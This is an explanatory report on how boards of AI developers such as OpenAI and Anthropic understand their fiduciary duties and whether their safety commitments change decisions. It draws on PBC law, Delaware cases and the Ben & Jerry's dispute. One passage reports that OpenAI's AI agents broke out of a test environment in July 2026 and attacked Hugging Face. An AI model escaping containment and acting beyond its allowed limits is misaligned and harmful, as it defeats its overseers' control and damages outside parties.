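# How the boards of AI developers understand their duties, and whether their safety commitments change decisions

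## What a board does and what directors owe

A board of directors holds final authority over how a company operates and answers for how its managers use their power. At most companies, the board's safety work concerns accidents, faulty products and breaches of the law. At the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, it can also include deciding whether to release a model that might help someone break into a computer network or make a weapon, or that might take harmful actions nobody asked for. Several of these companies have promised to weigh such dangers against profit, and OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude) have written the promise into their legal structure. Whether the promise changes what a board decides depends partly on who can replace the directors and to whom the directors owe loyalty.

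### Stockholders, directors and executives

Stockholders, or shareholders, own the company's shares, which usually carry a claim on profits and a vote. They use their votes mainly to elect directors and to approve a few fundamental changes, such as a merger or a rewrite of the company's charter. They do not vote on products. A stockholder who dislikes how the company operates can try to elect other directors, sell the shares or, in some circumstances, sue.

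Directors appoint and can dismiss the chief executive, and they set the chief executive's pay. They also approve the largest decisions, such as buying another company, issuing new shares or taking on heavy debt. Most directors of a large company have other jobs and meet several times a year, so they depend on executives for much of what they know about the company. Boards divide some of their work among committees, which look more closely at subjects such as the accounts, pay and risk.

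Executives run the business. They hire staff and sign contracts. At an AI developer, they also decide which models to train and, usually, when a model is ready for release. The board considers a release only if the company's rules require it or the executives bring it to the board. Directors can therefore owe demanding duties without ever taking part in the decision that matters most for safety.

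A board can also have the formal authority to make a decision but lack the practical power to uphold it. OpenAI's board had the right to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023. He returned to the job five days later, after what TIME described as a pressure campaign by Microsoft (OpenAI's main investor), venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable equity in the company.

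Shareholders' votes for the board need not be proportional to their investment either. In the simplest arrangement each share has one vote, but many technology companies give their founders shares with extra votes. Anthropic has gone further by giving a single share 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. That share belongs to a company that the seven co-founders organized. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that it had closed its first sale of shares to the public, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or roughly $93.5 billion in all. Each of those shares has one vote. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) quotes a warning in the prospectus, the document that describes the offering to investors, that ordinary holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes.

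OpenAI separates ownership from control in a different way. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, held 26% of the operating company as of March 2026, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%, according to a plain-language guide to the governance of both developers (jeanne-s, 2026). The Foundation can nevertheless appoint and remove the operating company's directors, which Microsoft cannot do despite its larger stake.

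Anthropic has an outside body with a similar power over most of its board: the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, the trustees cannot directly dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They can elect and remove a majority of the directors, who can dismiss him. The Trust will not run day-to-day operations either, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO*. A trustee who objected to a model's release would have to persuade or replace the directors, who would then have to overrule the executives, all before the release.

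The Trust's members and the OpenAI Foundation's directors are mission guardians, meaning that investors do not choose them and they hold power over a company to protect its stated purpose.

### The duties of a director

A fiduciary duty, in company law, is a director's legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the organization they serve, and not for themselves. In the United States, these duties come mainly from the law of the state where the company is incorporated. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic have their headquarters in California but are incorporated in Delaware, so their directors' duties come mainly from Delaware law.

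Directors' duties are easier to see in a business unrelated to AI, such as a regional bus company whose board must decide whether to replace its fleet.

The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide. When considering a purchase, for example, a board meets this duty if it reads the maintenance records, compares several bids and questions the head engineer. It may well breach the duty if it approves the purchase in ten minutes without opening the papers.

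The duty of loyalty requires directors to put the company's interests ahead of their own. If a director's sister owns a dealership that hopes to sell buses to the company, that director must tell the other directors and should leave the decision to them.

Good faith means directors act honestly and for a proper purpose, and do not knowingly neglect their responsibilities or cause the company to break the law. Delaware courts treat it as part of the duty of loyalty. Directors who let the company skip legally required brake inspections because the fines cost less than the repairs are acting in bad faith, even if the company makes money and they gain nothing personally.

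Under the business judgment rule, courts don't second-guess a decision that informed, disinterested directors made in good faith. If a company buys buses that turn out to be unreliable and loses a fortune, a stockholder who sues the directors will ordinarily lose, because judges examine how the board reached its decision rather than whether the decision was wise. The rule applies whether the board pays extra for the safest buses on the market or buys the cheapest ones the law allows.

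The oversight duty requires directors to set up, and attend to, a system that brings serious risks and breaches of law to the board's notice. The bus company needs some way for reports of brake failures to reach its directors, and the directors cannot ignore those reports. It is hard to hold a director liable for breaching this duty, because a stockholder generally has to show something close to bad faith, not just that the system worked badly. Examples include a board that made no attempt to create a reporting system or that knowingly disregarded clear warnings.

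These duties apply to an AI developer without much change. Care requires directors to study the results of the safety tests before they vote on a release. A director with a large personal investment in a chip supplier has a loyalty problem when the board votes on a contract with that supplier. Oversight requires a system for reporting evidence of a model's dangerous behavior to the board. But a board could meet all of these duties and still approve a risky release, because the duties govern how directors decide and for whose benefit, and largely leave the choice to them.

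### To whom loyalty runs

Whose interests directors must serve depends on the organization's legal form. Three forms matter for AI developers, and the clearest way to compare them is to apply each to the same decision.

Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel (its chief lawyer), told TIME in 2024 that a company gains a clear economic advantage from having the best model on the market for longer. But he also said that the longer its researchers can test a finished model, the more confident they can be that launching it would be safe. Suppose the testers ask for three more months and a rival is about to launch.

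In an ordinary corporation, directors owe loyalty to the company and its stockholders. The usual understanding in Delaware is that they should aim at the long-run value of the stockholders' investment. They may grant the three-month delay if they honestly believe that a harmful release would bring lawsuits, drive away customers or provoke regulators. The decision is much harder to defend if they announce that the delay will leave stockholders permanently worse off and that they chose it for the sake of humanity. The business judgment rule protects many decisions that lower profits for a year or several years, and a financial loss does not prove a breach of duty. jeanne-s writes that the best interest of such a company essentially means "maximize profits for shareholders", and that stockholders can sue over a decision that obviously hurts them. This common shorthand is roughly right but understates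 the directors' freedom.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company, and a stated public benefit. It can still pay dividends. Anthropic's stated benefit, according to its prospectus, is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. OpenAI's is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

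The directors of a PBC may grant the three months and say openly that they did so to protect people outside the company. They may also launch on schedule if they have weighed the other interests. Israel told TIME that the form gives a board "a flexibility, not a mandate". He was speaking for the company and had spent the weekend after Altman's dismissal reassuring anxious investors and clients that the same could not happen at Anthropic. A modest reading of the directors' obligations suited that audience. But jeanne-s, who has no such audience and is critical of both companies, also reads the law to mean that directors must consider the public benefit but need not put it first.

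In its registration statement, Anthropic tells prospective investors that pursuing its public benefit could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, at a cost to near-term stockholder value, according to NDTV Profit. Such warnings also protect companies against later complaints from investors. This one is good evidence that Anthropic has kept the freedom to put safety first, but weak evidence of how often its board will do so. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told The Korea Times that "the real test emerges if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

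A nonprofit has no stockholders. It may earn money, but it cannot pay out profits to owners, and its directors owe their loyalty to its stated charitable purpose. If they conclude that an early launch would damage that purpose, they should grant the three months whatever the rival does. They still owe a duty of care, so they cannot be reckless with the organization's money. The state's attorney general (its chief legal officer), rather than stockholders, supervises whether they keep to the purpose. OpenAI's directors were in this position in 2023. They sat on the board of a nonprofit that controlled a business and, as TIME reported, had no fiduciary duty to increase profits for shareholders.

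OpenAI now combines two of the forms. Its nonprofit Foundation sits above a PBC, OpenAI Group, which develops the models and takes in investors' money. According to jeanne-s, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained a further condition when OpenAI restructured in 2025: on safety and security decisions, the PBC's directors must put the mission ahead of stockholders' profits rather than balance the two. On this account, the directors should treat the request for three more months much as a nonprofit's board would, but ordinary commercial questions, such as the price of a subscription, stay under the PBC's balancing rule.

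Directors owe the same duties no matter who elected them. Israel pointed out that even the Anthropic directors whom the Trust selects owe fiduciary obligations to the company's stockholders. The Trust's influence comes from its power to choose and remove directors. It cannot instruct them to disregard the stockholders, and a director who did so could not use the Trust's instructions as a defense.

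### The main developers in December 2026

A company's legal form, how its directors are elected, and whether it has a safety body are separate facts, and a company can score high on one and low on another. In this comparison, a safety-specific power is a power over safety decisions specifically, above all the power to delay or stop a release. The general authority every board has over its executives does not count, and neither does a committee's power only to review and advise.

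According to jeanne-s, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI Foundation's board can halt the release of a model even when the company considers it safe.

At Anthropic, by contrast, the Trust generally has authority to elect and remove a majority of the directors on the authorized board, according to the company's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US securities regulator two days before its shares began trading. Vonk puts the number at four of seven seats. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, cautions that one of the Trust's seats is "trickier" than the others. A vacancy can also leave the Trust's directors without a majority of sitting directors. In early October, before the listing, one of the Trust's four seats was vacant, which left three directors of its choosing on a board of six, according to loops (2026),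 in *Anthropic's corporate structure*.

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to Reuters in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Reuters did not report that the committee can stop a release.

The other four developers belong to ordinary corporations, and at three of them the founders' votes matter more than anyone else's. Mark Zuckerberg holds super-voting shares in Meta, the owner of Facebook, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held a majority of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, through shares with ten votes each. Elon Musk's xAI became part of his rocket company, SpaceX, in 2026, and SpaceX's listing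 that year concentrated power with him, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Microsoft has one vote per share and no controlling shareholder. Directors of all four corporations owe the ordinary duties, including oversight.

| Developer | Legal form | Who elects the directors | Body with a safety-specific power | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
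| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation, which can also remove them | Yes: the SSC can halt a release | Independent account by jeanne-s, as of March 2026 |
| Anthropic | PBC | The Trust elects a majority; stockholders elect the rest, and the co-founders' share has 50.1% of that vote | None known that can stop a release; the board has a safety and risk committee | Legal filing by Anthropic, November 17, 2026; press report in The Standard for the committee |
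| Alphabet (Google) | Ordinary corporation | Stockholders; Page and Brin hold a majority of votes | None known | Publicly known structure as of 2025 |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Stockholders; Zuckerberg has super-voting rights | None known | Press report in The Next Web for the votes; publicly known legal form as of 2025 |
| Microsoft | Ordinary corporation | Stockholders, with one vote per share | None known | Publicly known structure as of 2025 |
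| xAI, within SpaceX | Ordinary corporation | Stockholders; voting power is concentrated with Musk | None known | Press report in The Straits Times for Musk's power; publicly known legal form as of 2025 |

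## Three views of whether safety commitments bind AI companies' boards

Of the six developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic have mission guardians, so most of the dispute over safety commitments concerns those two companies. Some people see the commitments as legal obligations that directors must obey and have obeyed. Skeptics think investors, founders and staff get their way whatever the documents require. A newer, opposite criticism is that the guardians have too much power, answer to nobody, and can damage their own mission as well as lose investors' money.

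### The case that the commitments bind

Those who think safety commitments bind boards can point to the wording of OpenAI's legal documents. Under the charter of its operating company, dated October 28, 2025, directors deciding safety and security matters "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest" (quoted in Fried and Reiter, 2026, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*). The charter also protects directors from liability for following this rule, so fear of a stockholder lawsuit gives a cautious director little reason to favor profit.

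The campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) regards OpenAI's restructuring as a major loss for the public, but it counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured, and considers this rule the most important. The OpenAI Foundation also kept its power to appoint the company's directors, and it can still halt a release through its Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

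In December 2024, OpenAI had announced a weaker plan that would have left the nonprofit with a large stake but without control. It dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with both attorneys general, according to a notice to its employees that Fried and Reiter cite. A legal obligation to the mission thus changed a decision the company had already announced, although the pressure came from state officials rather than OpenAI's directors.

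The committee has also used its power, according to sworn testimony. Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its leaders, that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. He said its requests for more data had also held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. Kolter has an interest in describing his committee as effective, and Not For Private Gain point out that the public still lacks details of when and why the committee used its powers. But he was under oath, and the campaign accepts his account as proof that OpenAI has honored this part of the agreements. In its audit of 20 commitments, the campaign rates five as kept, eight as presumably kept, three as "potentially noncompliant" and none as plainly broken. A rating of "presumably kept" often means only that no breach has become public.

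At Anthropic, the case rests on the Trust's power to choose most of the directors. Under the charter in force in early 2026, the company could not dilute that majority by adding seats without the Trust's consent. Stockholders can change the arrangement if enough of them agree, but Anthropic's legal advisers wrote that the required share rises over time because of "the increasing need for commitment as the company's technology grows more powerful". Fried and Reiter, who examined both companies, report no case in which directors chosen by the Trust stopped a decision.

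Supporters of such structures also argue more generally that advanced AI could endanger society as a whole in ways that ordinary corporate governance cannot handle, according to Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of 'self-appointed mission guardians'* (2026). On this view, if a company's mistake could hurt millions of people who own no shares, someone inside the company should be able to put those people first.

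### The case that they are mostly for show

Former OpenAI employees were among those who signed the campaign's first open letter in 2025. Five people who work for two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, wrote the campaign's September 2026 report. They don't dispute that the powers exist, but they doubt that the people who hold them have the independence, time and information to use them.

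Their complaint about independence is that every director of the Foundation except Kolter also sits on the board of the company that the Foundation supervises. The agreements gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to name a second director who would serve only the Foundation. By September it had not done so, and it had added two people, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Each runs a company that OpenAI profiles on its website as a customer.

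The SSC's members serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have any staff of their own. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk trial that the operating company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". The company lends people to the Foundation under an agreement that is not public, so the committee may have more help than outsiders can see, but that help would come from employees of the company whose work it reviews.

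The campaign's best evidence about information comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By OpenAI's account, its staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 and advised that stopping it "was not required". The company took a week to notice the attack, according to a Reuters report that the campaign cites. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the SSC had heard about the earlier warnings. The committee can oversee model development as well as releases, but this harm came during testing, long before anyone would have asked the committee to approve a release.

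Legal scholars make a broader argument, which Fried and Reiter call the standard critique. Guardians have votes but bring no money, which AI developers need in enormous amounts. For this reason, Roberto Tallarita wrote in 2023 that "[e]ven creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive". Gad Weiss described several sources of pressure: investors who pay in stages can withhold the next payment, a large technology partner can withhold its support, and an indispensable founder can threaten to leave. An unsigned note in the *Harvard Law Review* added employees who hold stock, who stand to gain more from profit than from the mission. Ronit Levine Schnur and Moran Ofir concluded that the influence of public-interest directors at such companies is "largely symbolic".

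Sam Altman's return after OpenAI's board dismissed him fits this account closely. Two of the directors who had dismissed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, argued in *The Economist* in 2024 that AI companies must not govern themselves. They had experienced the pressure first-hand, but they also had a personal stake in how people explained their defeat.

Kolter's testimony is harder for the skeptics to explain, because a committee that existed only for show would not delay models. But it is consistent with a more moderate version of their view, in which guardians might win most small disputes and lose the large ones. Delaying a model may do the company little harm, and executives may accept it to avoid a quarrel. Removing a chief executive, or giving up a profitable model for good, threatens the money and jobs of people who can fight back.

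### The case that guardians have too much power

Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, accept that guardians may do too little but argue that they may also do too much. A company that installs guardians, they write, must believe that it should serve society as well as its investors, that directors chosen by investors cannot be trusted to do so, and that people who answer only to themselves can be. Fried and Reiter dispute the last belief. They describe guardians as "agents without principals", whom nobody can replace for doing a bad job. Investors can pay executives according to profit, but nobody can write a contract that pays guardians according to how much humanity benefits.

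The paper's central term is "double trouble", which means that guardians harm or endanger investors and also bring about the opposite of what they believed their mission required. Fried and Reiter insist on both parts because if guardians cost investors money but advance the mission, the arrangement may be working as its designers intended. They call the danger of double trouble "Ben & Jerry's risk".

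They find only three companies that combine outside investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia also have bodies that protect a mission, but no outside investors. Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk have outside investors, but their profits usually serve the mission, because the trust that controls Hershey needs them to pay for a school and the foundation that controls Novo Nordisk needs them to pay for medical research.

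### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and made progressive causes part of the business. By 1999 the share price had dropped nearly 50% from its peak, and in 2000 the consumer-goods group Unilever bought the company. To secure the deal, Unilever agreed to a board of 11. Unilever filled two seats, one with the chief executive it appointed. The other nine belonged to independent directors, who elected one another and chose their own successors. Only a majority of the independent directors could remove one of them.

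Unilever controlled finance and operations. The independent directors had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the brand's integrity. They could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways they reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity.

For about 20 years the two sides settled their disputes in private. In 2008, for example, the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont. The independent directors objected that this would devastate the local economy, and Unilever kept the plant open, according to a complaint the board later filed in court.

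The private truce ended in July 2021, after the board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, decided that sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank were inconsistent with the brand's integrity. Over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the license of Avi Zinger, who made and sold its ice cream in Israel, when the license expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive also promised that the company would stay in Israel under a different arrangement, but the board publicly disowned that promise. Fried and Reiter argue that the company could not have kept the promise without continuing the West Bank sales, because Israeli law forbids sellers to refuse customers based on where they live.

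At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund alone held $111 million of the company's stock. Zinger sued, as did a group of Unilever's investors. In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him the rights to sell the ice cream indefinitely in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors had tried to end his license, which had 18 months left to run, but the settlement left him owning the local business outright.

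The second half of double trouble is therefore well documented, but the size of the harm to investors is less certain. Fried and Reiter note that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement and that its chief executive said in September 2022 that he would leave. But Unilever published disappointing results in the same week, and the article they cite for the fall in its shares has a headline about rising commodity prices. The Reuters article they cite for the chief executive's departure has a headline about a failed deal with the drug company GSK and the arrival of an activist investor. The lawsuits and the pension funds' sales are firmer evidence of harm than the $10 billion. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

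The board sued Unilever in 2022 and again in 2024, and in December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice-cream brands into a new company, Magnum. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit that counted past service, which made Mittal and two other directors ineligible. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Ben & Jerry's charitable foundation later joined the lawsuit, saying that Magnum had stopped funding it. According to Marrow's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*, Magnum replied that its changes were "wholly aligned with the merger agreement".

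On August 21, 2026, a federal judge dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. He held that the merger agreement gave the independent directors and the foundation no right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. They could still challenge the new eligibility rules, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). Days later, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signaled that it would replace the foundation. In *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026), Cohen said the company had added the directors improperly, and a spokesperson responded that the appointments followed the merger agreement.

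These events came after the paper and complicate its argument. Fried and Reiter describe the Ben & Jerry's directors as "fully insulated", meaning that investors could not remove them. Yet the owner did remove them, or at least made it impossible for them to stay. Fried and Reiter acknowledge this in a footnote. They answer that the removals may prove unlawful, and that all the parties had treated the directors as unaccountable for more than four years, while the damage was done. That is a fair point about the harm to Unilever. But a skeptic could use the same history to argue that the party with the money wins in the end, even against directors with a written right to choose their own successors.

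### Should investors be able to remove guardians?

OpenAI is the paper's second example of double trouble. Based on press accounts, Fried and Reiter believe its directors dismissed Altman at least partly over safety. The dismissal endangered the investors' whole stake, and all but one of those directors then lost their seats. Several of the most safety-minded researchers eventually left. Fried and Reiter concede that the directors may have had other motives, and claim only that OpenAI "may well" have become less safe.

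Fried and Reiter's remedy is a "kill switch", a rule that lets a large majority of stockholders end the guardians' power. Anthropic has one, although it had not disclosed the required majority when the paper appeared. The threat of removal should deter guardians from extreme decisions. Fried and Reiter doubt that investors would use the switch when humanity is really in danger, partly because few investors would then oppose the guardians and partly because investors would fear public criticism or government intervention. Investors should therefore use it mainly when the guardians are being unreasonable. In a shorter account of the paper, Fried and Reiter predict that any company that installs guardians in future will copy Anthropic.

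The paper acknowledges that the switch also makes it more likely that guardians will do too little, and it leaves open whether society is better off with guardians at OpenAI whom investors cannot remove. Its advice is much firmer for investors than for the public.

The switch gives the final decision back to investors, so the argument for it depends on investors recognizing a real danger. In most disputes over a release, the cost of waiting will be obvious and the danger will be uncertain. Companies install guardians because they expect investors to judge badly in that situation.

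The best reply to the paper is that the two failures it describes happened because the guardians had too little power or misjudged how much they had. The Ben & Jerry's directors failed in Israel because Unilever could hand the business to Zinger without them. OpenAI's directors failed because Microsoft offered jobs to employees who threatened to leave. Fried and Reiter concede in a footnote that the Ben & Jerry's directors may not have understood "the limits of their own power". Making guardians easier to remove would not fix either problem.

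The sample is also small and probably skewed. A boardroom crisis makes the news, but a quiet objection that saves a factory or delays a model usually becomes public only if somebody sues. Fried and Reiter describe two decades of such quiet disputes at Ben & Jerry's. The directors did not fail completely after 2021, either. In their settlement, Unilever promised $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups and $2 million a year for Palestinian almond farmers. Fried and Reiter count these payments as money extracted by obstruction, but a supporter of the board would count them as progress for the mission, if Unilever pays. Some of the payments are still disputed in the lawsuit.

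The reply does not answer the paper's complaint about accountability. Nine people who chose one another took a position on a foreign conflict under an agreement that tied them to the company's "historical social mission", which a charter called "nonpartisan". The phrase "the benefit of humanity" leaves even more room for interpretation. But people other than investors may be able to check guardians who misuse that freedom. At OpenAI, the attorneys general can in principle intervene when the Foundation strays from its mission, although Tallarita doubts that such officials have the time and staff to do it well.

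Fried and Reiter do not expect a repeat at OpenAI soon. The directors have changed, and rivals have caught up, so holding back one company's models would protect the public less. Engineers could also take an abandoned project elsewhere. Fried and Reiter worry more about the guardians of 20 years from now, whom nobody can predict. Their point about rivals also weakens the hopeful view of guardians, because society gains little from a board giving up a dangerous product if a competitor without guardians sells it instead.

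### When a commitment is substantive

People on different sides of this debate often mean different things by "bind". A rule can bind directors legally without affecting what they do. A commitment is substantive if it leads a company to make a decision it would not otherwise have made, and to give something up by doing so. Five questions help to identify substantive commitments.

1. Is there a power to stop a decision? A right to receive reports or give advice is not enough.
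2. Does the holder of the power learn of the matter in time? A veto over a release is useless if the harm happens in testing.
3. Can anyone overrule or remove the holder? This includes informal means, such as a threat by most of the staff to resign.
4. Has the holder used the power at a cost to the company? Delaying a model that was not ready anyway costs nothing.
5. Would the company have decided the same without the commitment? A developer may delay a model because it fears lawsuits or a scandal, and an ordinary board would do that too.

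The fifth question decides the matter, but nobody can observe what a company would have done in other circumstances. The best substitute is evidence that the company had a plan before the objection and changed it afterwards. The other four questions help to judge how far to trust an answer to the fifth. A power that nobody has used may still matter, since executives may avoid proposing things they expect whoever holds it to reject, though this is easier to claim than to prove.

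| Question | Waterbury plant, 2008 | Israeli license, 2021–2022 | OpenAI's two formal delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to stop the decision? | Doubtful: Unilever controlled operations | Yes, over uses of the trademark | Yes, over releases |
| Learned in time? | Yes | Yes | Yes, on those two occasions |
| Overruled or removed? | Unilever could probably have gone ahead | Yes: Unilever gave Zinger the rights | No pushback, according to Kolter |
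| Used at a cost? | Probably: Unilever kept a plant it had planned to close | Yes: lawsuits and pension funds' sales | Unknown |
| Same decision without it? | No, on the board's account | No, but the sales became permanent | Unknown |
| Basis | The board's court complaint | Court filings cited by Fried and Reiter | Sworn testimony |

The Waterbury plant is the only one of the three cases in which the guardians seem to have got what they wanted and we know what kind of sacrifice it took. It is also the case in which they had the least legal power. The license dispute passes most of the test but ended badly for the directors' cause, which shows that a commitment can be substantive and still be unwise.

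### Where the views part

The legal disagreement is narrower than it looks. Fried and Reiter and the defenders of OpenAI's structure read its charter similarly, as allowing or even requiring directors to ignore profit on safety matters. The skeptics accept the wording but ask who would enforce it. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the SSC its approval right or explained what counts as a "safety and security" decision. The Ben & Jerry's ruling illustrates the enforcement risk, because the directors there had detailed written powers but still could not sue on the company's behalf to defend them.

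Directors also act on what they believe the law requires, which may differ from what it actually requires. If OpenAI's directors privately think they owe investors a return, they won't use the freedom the charter gives them, as the skeptics expect. Fried and Reiter have more reason to worry if the directors think the mission justifies any loss. Both sides infer these beliefs from the directors' incentives or from a few public crises, and neither has measured them.

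The dispute over control is about whether guardians or investors prevail when they disagree. Both the skeptics and Fried and Reiter can be right, because guardians may be strong enough to start an expensive fight but too weak to win it, which is roughly what happened at Ben & Jerry's.

Whether safety commitments change decisions is the hardest point to settle. Defenders can cite Kolter's two delays, but skeptics can reply that OpenAI might have waited anyway. Fried and Reiter expect guardians to change some decisions and fear the changes will be for the worse. To choose between these accounts, outsiders would need to know the executives' planned release date, what the committee asked for, and what the company changed before releasing the model.

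## Does the law let directors put safety before profit, and who can enforce it?

American law gives directors a lot of freedom to put safety before profit, so they can generally keep a safety commitment even when it becomes expensive. The same freedom lets them put profit first, and very few people have the right to sue when they do.

### The argument that directors must maximize profit

The classic authority for a duty to maximize profit is *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company*, decided by the Michigan Supreme Court in 1919. In 1916 Henry Ford, who held most of the company's shares, stopped the large special dividends it had been paying, although it had a large surplus. He wanted to cut the price of a car from $440 to $360 and build a new plant, and he spoke of spreading the benefits of industry to as many people as possible. Two minority stockholders, the brothers John and Horace Dodge, sued. The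 court ordered the company to pay a dividend of about $19 million, reasoning that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders".

Michigan judgments don't bind Delaware courts. The nearest Delaware equivalent is *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), about the classified-advertising site Craigslist. The two men who controlled Craigslist charged for very few ads and had little interest in earning more. After eBay, which owned 28% of Craigslist, started a rival site, they adopted a "poison pill", which made it prohibitively expensive for eBay to buy more shares or for anyone to buy eBay's whole stake. They said they were protecting the site's culture of public service from future owners. Chancellor William Chandler struck the pill down. He held that directors of a for-profit company cannot defend a policy whose admitted aim is something other than increasing the company's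 value for its stockholders. He did not order Craigslist to raise its prices, and eBay had not asked him to.

Lawyers have often stated the rule without qualification. The law firm Akin Gump's briefing *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013) says directors of ordinary companies have traditionally had "a fiduciary duty to maximize stockholder value". Leo Strine, then chief justice of Delaware, defended a version of this view in *The Dangers of Denial* (2015), arguing that directors may help workers, customers or the public only as a means of promoting stockholders' welfare. Lynn Stout, a law professor, had already replied to such arguments in *Why We Should Stop Teaching Dodge v. Ford* (2008). She pointed out that the case's famous sentence about profit was unnecessary to the result, since the court could have ruled on the ground that a majority owner had mistreated minority owners.

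In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), an investor in Meta argued that its directors should consider the harm its products did to the wider economy, because most of its stockholders also hold shares in many other companies. The same reasoning would apply more strongly to an AI disaster. But the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the case, holding that directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that particular company. So an ordinary board has no duty to delay a dangerous model to protect its investors' other holdings, though it can delay one to protect its own company's future.

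### The reply from the business judgment rule

The court in *Dodge* ordered the dividend but refused to stop Ford from building the plant, writing that "the judges are not business experts." Courts have since extended this reluctance to almost everything a board does, through the business judgment rule.

*Shlensky v. Wrigley*, an Illinois case from 1968, shows how little a board needs to justify a decision that may reduce profit. The Chicago Cubs were the only major-league baseball team that played no night games at home. A stockholder sued the directors for refusing to install lights, which he said was losing the club money. According to his complaint, the club's president, Philip Wrigley, thought that baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would harm the neighborhood. The court dismissed the case without a trial. It reasoned that a worse neighborhood might deter spectators or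 reduce the ballpark's value, and it did not require proof that the directors had reasoned this way.

An AI developer's directors could justify a delay much more easily, because a company that depends on sales to banks and hospitals has an obvious interest in keeping their trust. Stockholders who disagree would do better to elect other directors than to sue.

The rule protects directors less well when they say openly that they are putting safety before profit. In the 2006 *Disney* case, the Delaware Supreme Court said that a director fails to act in good faith by intentionally acting for a purpose other than the company's best interests. A director who writes in the minutes that she is putting humanity ahead of the stockholders therefore gives a plaintiff better evidence than a colleague who votes the same way but cites the company's reputation. This gives boards an incentive to describe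 safety as good business, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell from a board's stated reasons whether a safety commitment changed its decision.

Directors have even less freedom when they sell the company. Under *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation who sell control for cash must seek the best price for stockholders. A bidder's better safety record would not justify accepting a lower offer.

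Delaware law does not govern all six developers. Microsoft is a Washington corporation, and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, reincorporated in Texas in 2024. Like Delaware, both states protect directors' honest business decisions. Texas also lets a listed company set a minimum shareholding of up to 3% for bringing a derivative suit, in which a stockholder sues the directors on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. In a company of SpaceX's size, a 3% stake is worth many billions of dollars.

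### How the public benefit corporation statute works

Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013, partly to give directors a legally safer way to pursue goals other than profit. The rules are in *Public Benefit Corporations*, part of the company law in the Delaware Code.

Section 362 requires the company to name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. It defines "public benefit" to include reducing harm as well as doing good, so preventing dangerous uses of AI would qualify.

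Section 365(a) requires the board to balance the interests of stockholders, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit. It doesn't rank the three or set a minimum weight for any of them. A board can therefore give safety a great deal of weight or very little and still claim to have balanced them.

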